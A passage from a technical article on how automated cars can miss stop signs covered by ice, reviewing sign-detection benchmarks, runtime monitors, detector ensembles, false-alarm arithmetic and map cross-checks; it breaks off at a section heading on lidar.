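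| Surface (friction) | Stopping distance at 25 mph | Speed at the sign after detection at 13 m | Distance past the sign when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (0.75) | 20 m | 22 mph | 7 m |
| Wet (0.25) | 37 m | 24 mph | 24 m |
| Icy (0.1) | 76 m | almost 25 mph | 63 m |

The car can't make up for a late detection by braking harder. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues use already assumes a deceleration of about 7.2 meters per second squared on dry asphalt, which takes nearly all the grip the tires have at that friction value. They describe this stop as comfortable, but most passengers would call it an emergency stop. A gentler stop at 3 meters per second squared would take about 32 meters, so the car would have to detect the sign even earlier. Reacting faster would help, but to stop within 13 meters the car would need to react within 0.4 seconds, and the average reaction times they cite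 for automated test cars in California are 0.82 to 0.93 seconds.

A late detection leaves traces in the recording, but it may be more dangerous than a complete miss. On a dry road, the car in this example would stop 7 meters past the sign, quite possibly in the near lane of the main road, whereas a car that never detects the sign crosses that lane in a second or two.

All five detectors scored the sign near zero until the car was 19 meters away. Because they agreed, an alarm triggered by disagreement between detectors would not have gone off.

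In a second drive, at 10 miles per hour or less, the mean score passed 0.75 at about 28 meters and mostly stayed high until 12 meters. Around 10 meters it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered at about 7 meters, just before the stopping distance of 6 meters. The person was again hiding part of the sign, and may have covered more of it as the camera's angle changed. This time the car could have stopped before the sign if its software had kept braking while the score was low.

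A person in front of a sign is an imperfect stand-in for ice, because more of the sign comes into view as the car moves, while ice covers the same part of the sign however close the car gets. The sign fills more pixels as the car approaches, but this only helps if the ice has left part of the sign visible.

One of the simulated runs resembles the iced sign more closely. The weather was clear and the sun was high, but the researchers had changed the sign's contrast, texture and color. The mean score was about 0.65 between 44 and 35 meters, then fell to 0.15 at 32 meters. It was 0.40 at the stopping distance of 25.6 meters and fluctuated until about 8 meters from the sign, after which it stayed high. At 30 miles per hour, a car that took one second to react from that point would have passed the sign before its brakes engaged. When the researchers combined an altered sign with dense fog and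 a low sun, the score at the stopping distance was 0.02. The alteration did not change the sign's shape, so these runs suggest that these detectors cannot reliably recognize a stop sign by its outline alone until the car is too close to stop.

Vassilev and colleagues picked the cases scored above to illustrate failures, so the scores don't show how often such failures occur. The first round of simulations covered 972 scenarios, combining three settings for each of five weather and lighting variables with four levels of obstruction, and a second round added 1,056 harsher ones. In many of these scenarios, the detectors found the sign in time. None included snow or ice. The simulator's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur at speed. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, and ones that a company trained on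 millions of its own road images would probably do better.

### Simulated snow and frost

Larger benchmarks do include snow, though their results are now dated. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) uses the best-known one for signs, CURE-TSD. The researchers started with 49 short videos filmed on Belgian roads and used video-effects software to add 12 kinds of degradation at five levels each, which turned 14,700 frames into 896,700. They set the levels by eye, so that at level 1 a person notices no effect on the signs and at level 5 small or distant signs are nearly impossible to see. They then tested the two best programs from a 2017 competition.

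Simulated snow cut the average detection rate of two programs by 72%, from 0.18 to 0.05. One program's rate fell from 0.29 to 0.04, while the other's fell only from 0.07 to 0.06. Both did badly even in clean video. The rates count a sign again in every frame, so a program with a low rate may still find a sign in a few close frames, and the numbers should not be read as miss rates for a car on the road today.

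Snow mainly caused the programs to miss more signs. Average precision (the share of alarms that were correct) fell only from 0.50 to 0.44, so a developer who judged the programs by their false alarms would have seen little change.

In the same tests, removing color reduced the first program's detection rate from 0.29 to zero but barely affected the second's. Temel and colleagues concluded that the first program relied heavily on color. An ice layer that turns a sign pale could therefore cause one company's detector to fail while another's still works, and an outsider would have to test both to find out which.

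*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier collection of more than two million cropped pictures of signs, tests a narrower skill. The program is given a picture of a sign and only has to name its type, either a stop sign or one of 13 others. The researchers trained simple programs on 7,292 clean pictures and tested them on 200,040 degraded ones. Severe loss of color lowered accuracy by at least 10% in the programs that used color. Strong blur or overexposure lowered it by at least 27% in every program, because these destroy the shapes inside the sign. White, bubbly ice probably acts more like blur and overexposure than like loss of color, since it both smears the letters and whitens the sign's face.

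*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested general object detection by applying 15 kinds of image damage, again at five levels, to three standard image sets. A widely used detector kept about 60% of its normal score on simple photographs and 33% on street scenes, which contain many small objects. The score combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so it can't be converted into a miss rate.

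Michaelis and colleagues also tested the detector on real photographs that people had labeled as snowy. It kept 85% of its clear-weather score, far more than the artificial tests might suggest. Going from day to night lowered the score more, to 72% of its daytime level. They warn that the weather in the photographs was often mild, and that many "rainy" ones show only a wet road. The 85% figure doesn't establish that winter is a minor problem, because the labels describe the weather in the scene, and a picture can count as snowy even if every sign in it is clean.

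Training on degraded pictures helps somewhat. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of their training pictures, repainted in the styles of random paintings, to make the detector depend less on surface texture. The detector then kept 47% of its score on damaged street scenes, up from 33%. In the *CURE-TSR* tests, adding 3,080 simulator pictures to the training set improved average accuracy in snow by about 2%, while adding artificial weather to existing pictures did not help on average, which suggests that new examples matter more than added effects. Michaelis and colleagues also cite work showing that training on one kind of damage does not carry over to others, so a detector trained on falling snow may be no better at recognizing a sign under ice.

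### Ice on the lens and ice on the sign

Nearly all the artificial conditions in these benchmarks affect the whole picture. The snow in CURE-TSD is a white glow over the entire frame, with falling flakes that merge into white patches at high severity levels. The frost that Michaelis and colleagues used is an overlay of ice crystals across the image. Such tests reproduce poor visibility or a dirty lens, but not a sign that is iced over on a clear morning.

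Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), an article from a German research institute, lists obscured signs, bad weather and failed cameras as causes of wrong driving decisions. These problems may lead to the same wrong decision, but some are easier for the car to notice than others. For example, in the image from a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree horizontal field of view (typical figures, assumed here), a stop sign 30 meters away is about 46 pixels wide and fills roughly 0.1% of the picture. If ice covers the sign, the other 99.9% still looks normal.

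Measurements of the whole picture can track widespread damage, such as ice on the lens. In their 2019 tests, Temel and colleagues compared each degraded video with its clean original and calculated how much the pattern of fine and coarse detail had changed. Rankings by this change and by lost detections had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method needs a clean video of the same scene, which a moving car doesn't have, so they suggested looking for a version that works without one. Even that version would respond to fog or a dirty lens, as visibility warnings like Tesla's are meant to do, but its measurement would barely change if ice covered one sign.

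The US Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports tests of five car models with level 2 assistance on a closed track in Ohio, in March 2018 and January 2019. Every vehicle tested with ice on its sensors failed to work properly. Modest amounts of slush on parts of a heated radar could also disrupt adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead. Light falling snow caused no problems for any of the cars.

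These tests covered lane keeping and cruise control, and none of the listed functions involved stop signs. However, one vehicle lost track of a lane line when a very small amount of snow lay on it, which resembles the iced sign because the target itself was covered. The cars are now seven or eight years old, and newer ones may do better.

Dirt on a lens can also leave a sign uncovered. In the 2017 benchmark, adding more dirt did not always lower accuracy, because the new spots often missed the sign. When a car is moving, the sign also shifts across the picture and can come out from behind a spot. Ice on a sign stays on it as the car moves, so an iced sign is harder than a dirty lens for both the detector and a check on the camera.

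### What production cars remember

Benchmarks usually score each picture separately, but a car that remembers a sign needs to detect it only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested for this memory in four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only on passing the spot. Ordinary frame-to-frame tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

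The evidence for stop signs is thinner because only two of the four cars could read them. One remembered the stop sign in every trial, and the other never did. Wang and colleagues ran each trial three times, which is enough to show that such a memory exists but not to estimate its reliability well. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

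A flickering detection matters less if the car remembers the sign. In the 10-mile-per-hour drive described above, a car with this kind of memory would have stored the sign before the score collapsed at 10 meters. Memory could also help with patchy ice. If a car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign during an approach, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 65% chance of detecting the sign at least once. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because every frame shows the same ice and the chances are therefore unlikely to be independent. If the ice keeps the score below the threshold for the whole approach, memory doesn't help, because the car never detects the sign.

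The memory also ends when the car passes the sign. A car that read the clean sign on Monday can't use that reading when the sign is iced over on Tuesday, unless it saved the sign in a map that it keeps between drives.

Wang and colleagues judged success by what the car displayed, but a car that displays a stop sign won't necessarily stop. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) reports older tests in which only one of three production cars, a BMW, recognized stop signs on posts. The BMW missed a sign held by a school crossing guard, and it didn't act on the signs it did recognize. When such a car misses a sign, the symbol is missing from the display, but the driver has to stop the car either way.

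Wang and colleagues tested four cars on a rooftop parking deck on sunny afternoons, and all four recognized unaltered signs in every trial. How any of them would perform with ice is still unknown.

### Few pictures of iced signs

Researchers tend to test sign recognition in the conditions they have pictures of. Snow was the only one of the 12 conditions in CURE-TSD that Temel and colleagues had not found in earlier collections of real sign pictures. A companion study, *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), shows simulated haze and shadow next to examples from other datasets, but simulated snow next to photographs from an image search.

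Newer collections are much bigger, but they have not clearly closed this gap. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merges existing datasets and internet pictures into a collection of more than a million images covering 454 types of sign. The collection includes a separate test for unclear pictures, such as blurred or partly hidden signs. The paper's examples of weather are sunny, rainy and foggy conditions. Among the sources, a Russian dataset has 105,509 examples and may well include winter scenes, but the Canadian one has only 204.

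| Collection | Size | What it offers for the iced sign |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSD (2019) | 896,700 video frames | Simulated snow over the whole picture |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | Over 1 million sign images | A test on unclear pictures; rain and fog among the named conditions |
| Chinese benchmark CCTSDB2021 | 18,356 street scenes | Weather categories, but signs sorted into only three broad groups |
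| Partly hidden signs (2025) | 5,746 photographs | Real obstructions, 26 types of sign |

*Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026), a paper on a new sign detector, reports results on three benchmarks, including the Chinese one. The Chinese benchmark sorts signs into mandatory, prohibitory and warning signs, so a good score on it doesn't show how well the detector handles stop signs. The three benchmarks also use labels that don't match, so the paper leaves open how well a detector trained on one would do on another. This matters when a car's detector is trained on signs in a warm country and then used in a cold one.

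The last collection in the table comes from *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025). Volunteers photographed visible and partly hidden signs on city streets, so the obstructions are real, but the coverage is uneven, with 1,243 pictures of the most common type of hidden sign and 7 of the rarest. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, lists four representative datasets for finding signs. One of them, GLARE, is devoted to sun glare, but none is devoted to snow or ice, though volunteers could photograph iced signs in the same way to build one.

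*SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection in snow, met the same shortage. It found no suitable pictures of snow-covered roads and generated 80,000 frames in a simulator, 60,000 of them with light, medium or heavy snow. Heavy snow hides the lane markings completely, so the method looks for roadside posts instead. A similar method for stop signs would look for the post, the sign's outline and the layout of the intersection. It would need training pictures in which the sign's face is hidden but the sign is still labeled as a stop sign.

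Companies that test in winter may have such pictures. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a company account that outsiders have not verified, reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, with regular driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also describes closed-course tests, simulation, and systems that heat and clean the sensors. According to Waymo, its software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal pavement and adjusts speed and braking to the available grip. These measures address the lens and the road surface, but the post does not mention covered signs.

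If the cars drove 50,000 snowy miles with one stop sign per mile, and ice or snow hid 1 sign in 200 (all three figures are invented), they would meet 250 hidden signs. If reviewers checked all 250 approaches and found no misses, the rule of three would put the miss rate on hidden signs below about 1.2%.

A direct test would be cheap by comparison. A tester could spray a spare stop sign with water on a freezing night, hang it near a clean one on a closed road, and drive past both signs by day and by night as the ice thickens. The clean sign would show whether the car was working normally, and the results would show the ice thickness at which each detector begins to fail.

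## Experiments with alarms that watch the detector itself

A detector gives confidence scores only to candidate objects. When ice keeps a stop sign's score below the threshold, the sign is left off the object list, so there is no low score to serve as a warning. The scores of other objects in view don't provide that warning either. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested an alarm that became more likely to go off as the highest score in a frame fell, and it did worse than guessing. They say this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains something the detector scores highly.

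Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence by building runtime monitors, separate programs that assess during the drive whether the main system can be trusted. Some monitors analyze the detector's internal activity, and others compare several models or check whether a picture resembles the training pictures. None of these experiments included iced signs, so how a monitor would handle one has to be inferred from its design.

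### What a missed object leaves behind

A typical detector proposes boxes that might contain an object, classifies the contents of each box as a type of object or as background, and then removes duplicates. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced the misses of two standard detectors to the step that caused them. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, the most common cause was that the detector put a box around the object but then classified it as background. This caused 58% of the misses in one detector and 78% in the other, and 83% and 95% on pictures from robots exploring underground.

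One of the two detectors first rates each region for how likely it is to contain any object. Whenever a later step dismissed a missed object as background, the detector had already rated that object highly. Miller and colleagues suggest using a highly rated region without a detection as a warning. This warning would not have worked for 20% of that detector's misses on the everyday photographs, because no proposed box fitted the object.

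The detector probably draws a box around a stop sign under clear ice and then discards the box, as it does with some other objects. If the ice is thick and white, the detector may not draw a box at all.

### The false negative alarm for traffic signs

The only one of these monitors built for road signs is the alarm by Rahman and colleagues. It uses the detector's feature maps, which are grids of numbers (here 64 by 64 cells) that show how strongly a layer reacted to each part of the picture. The alarm works in four steps:

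1. It takes one feature map, keeps the strongest reaction in each cell, and marks the cells above a cutoff. The marked cells form patches, which the paper calls excited regions.
2. It draws a box around each patch, skipping the parts of the picture where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each box, it collects the strongest reaction in each of 4,640 channels, taken from 33 feature maps.
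4. A second, smaller network takes those 4,640 numbers and classifies the patch as a missed sign or an "imposter", such as a bright shop window.

Rahman and colleagues trained the second network without changing the detector. They ran the finished detector on Belgian pictures in which people had labeled the signs. A patch counted as a missed sign if it overlapped a labeled sign closely enough, and as an imposter otherwise.

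They then set the alarm to catch 80% of the misses and measured its precision:

| Weather | Belgian test pictures | German test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Simulated rain | 89.1% | 83.0% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 79.3% |

The German column is more impressive because neither the detector nor the alarm had trained on German pictures. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues trained another network to spot missed signs from the picture inside each discarded candidate box. At the same detection rate, only 49% of its alarms were correct in normal Belgian weather and 26% in fog. The detector's internal reactions therefore seem to hold information that is hard to recover from the picture alone.

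The paper's 80% detection rate covers only patches that the second network could classify, so a missed sign that produced no patch seems to fall outside the calculation. A thickly iced sign could be such a case. If the people labeling the training pictures overlooked an iced sign, the patch at that spot would also count as an imposter, and the second network would learn to ignore it.

The alarm also fits only one detector. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that two networks trained for the same task make different errors, so the ideal alarm for each is different too. A company that updates its detector every few weeks would have to retrain and retest the alarm each time.

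### Judging the whole frame

Other monitors estimate only whether the detector has missed anything in the frame, not where the miss is. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) average the activity of four of the detector's layers over the whole picture and train a small network on the averages. They report AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one set of urban driving pictures, the monitor scored 0.91 with one detector and 0.84 with another. On a larger and more varied set, it scored 0.80 and 0.72.

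Averaging over the picture works poorly for stop signs, because a distant sign fills so little of the frame that even a strong reaction to it would barely change the average. The objects in these tests were vehicles and people. Some false alarms came from frames where the detector had found distant cars that nobody had labeled. Keser and Knoll consider these alarms useful for finding missing labels. But a vehicle would gain nothing by slowing down for them, because the detector had already found the cars.

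The monitor in *TRIM* also evaluates whole frames, but it tracks the detector's activity over time and works with lidar instead of a camera. For every channel in selected layers, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version reduces each frame to 1,920 of these statistics. A small network takes the statistics from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 meters long and 11 meters wide in front of the car.

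Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 6,019 frames from NuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and 15% of the frames contained such a miss. Using four frames instead of one raised the ranking score from 0.686 to 0.704. The false alarms show how weak a signal this still is:

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Share of frames without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
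| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

When set to flag 99% of the bad frames, every version also flagged more than 90% of the good ones. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as a supporting signal, not as an alarm on its own. The monitor's final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

Following the detector's activity over time would probably help less with an iced sign. When a miss develops gradually, as when a cyclist disappears behind a parked truck, earlier frames contain useful evidence, but ice covers the sign in every frame.

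Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the detector with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on a vast number of pictures. One network condenses the detector's internal activity into 64 numbers, and another does the same for the foundation model's description of the same picture. Each list of numbers is treated as an arrow in a 64-dimensional space. Training on photographs of people adjusts the networks so that the two arrows point the same way if the detector found everyone and diverge if it missed someone. In use, a wide angle between the arrows triggers the alarm. Two random arrows in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a picture that neither model can interpret should trigger the alarm by default.

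With the monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all pictures. The monitor sets aside pictures in which the detector probably missed someone, but it does not find the missed people, and the car still has to decide what to do about those pictures. For pictures with rain, snow or fog, the gain was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar pictures, including sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, which its results contradict.

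In principle this design suits the iced sign best, because a general model might recognize a white octagon on a post at an intersection. But the foundation model receives a picture shrunk to 518 by 518 pixels and returns one description of the whole scene. A sign 46 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel camera image would shrink to about 12 pixels. The monitor would also need training on labeled pictures of missed signs, and few such pictures show ice. Running a second large model takes time, although Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames. With two checks a second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 7 meters between checks.

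### Unfamiliar pictures

Out-of-distribution detection flags images that differ from those in the training set, on the theory that a detector is reliable on familiar images and unreliable on others. It is practical because developers can build such a monitor without collecting any examples of missed objects.

Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar pictures is the wrong goal for a monitor. A network is often right about such pictures. When they brightened a set of test pictures by a moderate amount, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one. A network can also be wrong about pictures that closely resemble its training set, and the monitor would accept those errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add that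 the usual methods don't measure unfamiliarity properly. Many measure the model's uncertainty, but a model can be uncertain about an ordinary picture. Larger models and more training data did not solve the problem.

Tests by Zimmermann and colleagues support this criticism. On ordinary photographs, three out-of-distribution methods had ranking scores between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing, while their monitor scored 0.93. The comparison favors their monitor because it was trained on labeled failures, but the results still show that most misses in ordinary photographs don't look unusual.

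The iced stop sign would be hard for these methods for the same reason. On a clear morning after freezing rain, the picture shows a salted road, bare trees and a pale plate on a post, and nearly all of it resembles pictures in the training set. Heavy snowfall, by contrast, changes the whole picture and could set off the alarm for hours, even if the car detected every sign. Developers would presumably add snowy pictures to the training set. That would stop the false alarms, but a white plate in a white landscape would then resemble the training set even more closely.

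### Detectors that disagree

Another approach is to run several detectors at once, called an ensemble, and raise an alarm when they disagree. It works only if their errors differ. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measure this with a quantity they call coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|E_1(x) \cap E_2(x) \cap \dots \cap E_N(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

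Here $S$ is the set of pictures and $E_i(x)$ is the set of errors that detector $i$ makes in picture $x$, counting both misses and false detections. $O(x)$ contains every object that is really in the picture or that any detector reports. The fraction is the share of objects that all $N$ detectors get wrong. No voting rule can correct those errors, because no detector is right about those objects.

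In pictures from a driving simulator, coverage rose from 0.806 with one detector to 0.956 with five, so all five detectors were wrong on 4.4% of the objects. If each had independently been wrong on 19.4% of the objects, all five would have been wrong on only 0.03%. The comparison is rough because the real detectors had different error rates, but the actual share is more than a hundred times larger.

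Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector together reached a coverage of about 0.84, while the best pair of unrelated designs reached 0.93. A single detector fed by five cameras spread over 1.2 meters reached 0.90. Extra cameras can help when something near the car blocks one camera's view, but ice on the sign would appear in all of their images.

The detectors also disagreed about many objects. Nagao and Machida report that all five were right about only 63% of the objects. All five were wrong about 4%, so they disagreed about roughly a third. An alarm for every disagreement would go off constantly, yet it would stay silent at an iced sign that all five missed. Five detectors that learned stop signs from red plates with white letters could easily all miss that sign, much as the five in the government test described earlier all failed to find a partly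 hidden sign in time.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tried both approaches in a Volkswagen ID.3. Their Function Monitor compares the objects that a camera model and a lidar model find in a zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed and steering. Their Anomaly Monitor flags unfamiliar scenes in the camera picture. In a parking lot, they put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not recognize a vehicle, so the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. In another run, a person lay on the ground, a posture missing from the training data, and the Anomaly Monitor stopped the car.

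These were demonstrations and did not count misses or false alarms. The full design includes a switch to a simpler backup system, which Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated. The backup groups lidar points and treats box shapes as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. It might keep the car from hitting a van on the main road, but it couldn't make the car stop at an empty intersection.

After the run with the person on the ground, the researchers retrained the system on the recording, and the Anomaly Monitor no longer flagged the scene. That was correct, because the perception model had also learned to recognize the person. With an iced sign, the monitor could learn to treat the scene as normal while the detector still misses the sign. Developers would have to check that the detector had improved before they let the monitor stop flagging such scenes.

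### How often an alarm is right

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if misses are rare. Suppose the car misses 1 sign in 10,000 approaches, and an alarm catches 80% of those misses and fires falsely on 1% of the other approaches. The probability that a given alarm is right is

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.008$$

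or about 0.8%. In 10 million approaches there would be 1,000 misses. The alarm would catch 800 of them and go off falsely about 100,000 times. For half of all alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%, more than a hundred times lower. People often overlook this effect, known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of it in software that searches photographs of structures for rare damage.

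The same arithmetic changes how the published results look. The detector of Rahman and colleagues missed about 540 of the 2,162 Belgian test signs, so misses were common. Catching 80% of them at 90% precision means about 430 correct alarms and 48 false ones in 1,850 pictures, or a false alarm in roughly 2.6% of pictures. The last column of this table assumes one judgment per approach and 1 miss in 10,000:

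| Monitor | Misses caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms if misses are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 1% | does not apply | 0.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, normal weather | 80% | about 2.6% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | 80% | 50% | 22% | 0.02% |

A real car would do worse. It processes many frames per approach and has no advance information about which stretches of road have a stop sign, so any frame on any road could set off the alarm.

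If freezing rain raises the miss rate to 3 in 100 approaches and the false alarm rate stays at 1%, about 71% of alarms are correct, a larger share than without ice. The car could therefore give alarms more weight when the temperature and recent weather make ice likely. The false alarm rate might also rise in those conditions, though, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Measuring low false alarm rates takes a lot of driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict collisions and compares them at false alarm rates from one every two minutes to two per minute. It describes one per hour as a rate relevant to deployment, but the NuScenes validation drives total only 50 minutes. By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms in 50 minutes could still have a true rate of up to 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence.

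### What the car can do with an alarm

Whether an alarm is worth having depends on the consequences of responding to it. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this for robots whose monitors can interrupt a task that seems to be failing. For each monitor, it works out a break-even false alarm rate, above which false alarms do more harm than the monitor prevents. In one setting, the break-even rate was 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.3%. In another, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.0%. Both monitors therefore did more harm than good, even though the first caught 88% of failures.

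A similar calculation works for the stop sign. At 0.8% precision, about one alarm in 125 catches a real miss. If one miss in 1,000 would have caused a crash, then about 125,000 alarms prevent one crash, assuming the response always works. If the car eases off for each alarm and loses five seconds, preventing one crash adds about 174 hours of delay in total, which many people would accept. If the car brakes hard each time, and one hard stop in 50,000 causes a rear-end collision (an invented figure), the braking causes 2.5 crashes for each one it prevents.

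Slowing down gently is therefore the most defensible immediate response. On a slippery road with a friction value of 0.25, the formula used earlier gives a stopping distance of 51 meters at 30 miles per hour and 26 meters at 20. The lower speed also gives the car more time to detect the sign and any van on the main road. But passengers and following drivers would notice if the car kept slowing down for no visible reason. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that several standard monitors raised so many false alarms that the driving function would often have to disengage. The paper's own monitor, built from readable rules, prevented a comparable amount of hazard with far fewer interruptions. For stop signs, acting on the alarm only near an intersection could reduce interruptions while still preventing much of the hazard.

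The car can also check again for a sign, as Rahman and colleagues propose. Their alarm locates the suspected sign, so the software could enlarge that part of the image and apply a lower detection threshold there. Doing this for one patch on a few approaches would cause far less needless braking than lowering the threshold everywhere. The software could also check a map or another sensor. A monitor that evaluates only the whole frame gives no location, so the software would have to search the entire image again.

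Asking a remote person is slower. In the design of Aslam and colleagues, a control center receives the camera and lidar data, and an operator can change the driving mode, stop the car or steer it remotely. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 100 meters in 7.5 seconds, so the operator has little time to connect, look and answer unless the car has already slowed down. The operator sees the same ice, but may still recognize the stop sign from its shape and the layout of the intersection. Remote staff also make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

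Saving the recording is the least demanding response to an alarm and may be the best use of an imprecise one. The fleet of 10,000 cars from earlier makes 200,000 stop-sign approaches a day and misses 20 signs. The alarm in the running example would save about 2,000 recordings a day, 16 of them real misses. Aslam and colleagues put the output of their sensors at 33.3 gigabytes per kilometer, so 200-meter recordings would total about 13 terabytes a day. At a minute per recording, reviewing them would take 34 hours of work a day. Reviewers who spent the same time on randomly chosen approaches would find one miss every five days. Even though 99% of its alarms would be false, the alarm would make the search about 80 times more productive. It would also save recordings of misses that lead to neither a crash nor a driver intervention, and so would not otherwise trigger a recording.

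The four misses a day that raise no alarm are unlikely to be a random sample of the 20. They would probably include the signs under the thickest ice, which leave the least activity inside the detector. If engineers retrain the detector only on the misses the alarm catches, the next version may learn to recognize a stop sign under a clear glaze and still miss one that is completely white.

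## Experiments that compare the detector with maps, other sensors and traffic

A thickly iced stop sign may affect the detector too little to trigger an internal alarm, so the car needs outside evidence of the sign. That evidence can come from a stored map, another sensor, the layout of the road or the behavior of other drivers. When one of these sources indicates a stop sign and the detector reports none, the disagreement reveals the miss while the car may still have time to brake.

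Another source of information helps only if it keeps working when the detector fails. A second camera might not, because it would face the same ice. Average accuracy can be a poor guide to how ice affects each source.

### Stored maps and how they go out of date

High-definition maps record lanes and other road features to within centimeters, and some also list stop signs. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) mentions a public map collection from Waymo that gives the position of each stop sign and the lanes it applies to. A car with such a map works out its own position, calculates where the sign should appear in the camera image, and checks whether the object list has a stop sign there. The map entry comes from an earlier survey, so ice on the sign doesn't affect it.

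The map also gives more warning than a camera. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) reports that front cameras recognize signs up to about 100 meters away. On the slickest ice, a car at 30 miles per hour needs roughly 107 meters to stop, so a car that relies on its camera could fail to stop in time even when the sign is clean.

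Roads change after the survey, though. Lambert and Hays divided six North American cities into squares 30 meters wide and used five months of fleet data to find permanent changes to lanes and crosswalks. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A car entered a changed square about once in 18,000 visits. Lambert and Hays did not count temporary changes, such as those from construction, which are more common.

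Lambert and Hays then trained networks to detect outdated maps. The program draws the map as it should look from the car's camera, stacks the drawing on the real picture, and estimates whether they match. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they altered correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk. The best version reached an accuracy of 84% in validation but only 73% on real changes, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 72% of the changed views and raised false alarms on 26% of the unchanged ones. If one in 18,000 map squares a car meets has changed, only about one alarm in 6,500 would be correct. Lambert and Hays concluded that the method was not yet accurate enough to use in a car.

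They also left out traffic signs, which they thought object detectors should handle. The closest test is *Diff-Net* (2021), in which He, Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for changed traffic lights. A detector discards weak candidates before its finished list can be compared with the map, so Diff-Net instead compares the network's internal response to the camera picture with its response to a drawing of the mapped lights. On 44 clips with real changes, it chose the right category 72.5% of the time, against 55.8% for comparing a detector's finished list with the map. Adding information from earlier frames raised Diff-Net's result to 81%.

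The same design could preserve the weak signal from a partly iced sign. But Diff-Net sorts objects into correct on the map, to add and to delete, with no category for a sign that is present but hidden. It would probably mark a stop sign that ice has turned completely white for deletion.

*M3TR* (2024), which presents a method for completing partial maps, notes that later systems trained on artificially outdated maps still perform significantly worse on real ones. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) therefore combines realistic outdated maps with current maps and sensor data.

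A satellite picture can also serve as a rough map. *ReSMap* (2026) combines satellite pictures with the car's own cameras to draw the road layout. When the researchers blanked all seven cameras, one version still scored 46.9 out of 100, while a camera-only system fell to 0.2. The satellite pictures were taken several years apart from the drives, so even dated pictures can be useful. An upright sign is nearly invisible from above, but a picture taken in summer may show the stop line in front of it.

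### Lidar and the limits of cross-checking

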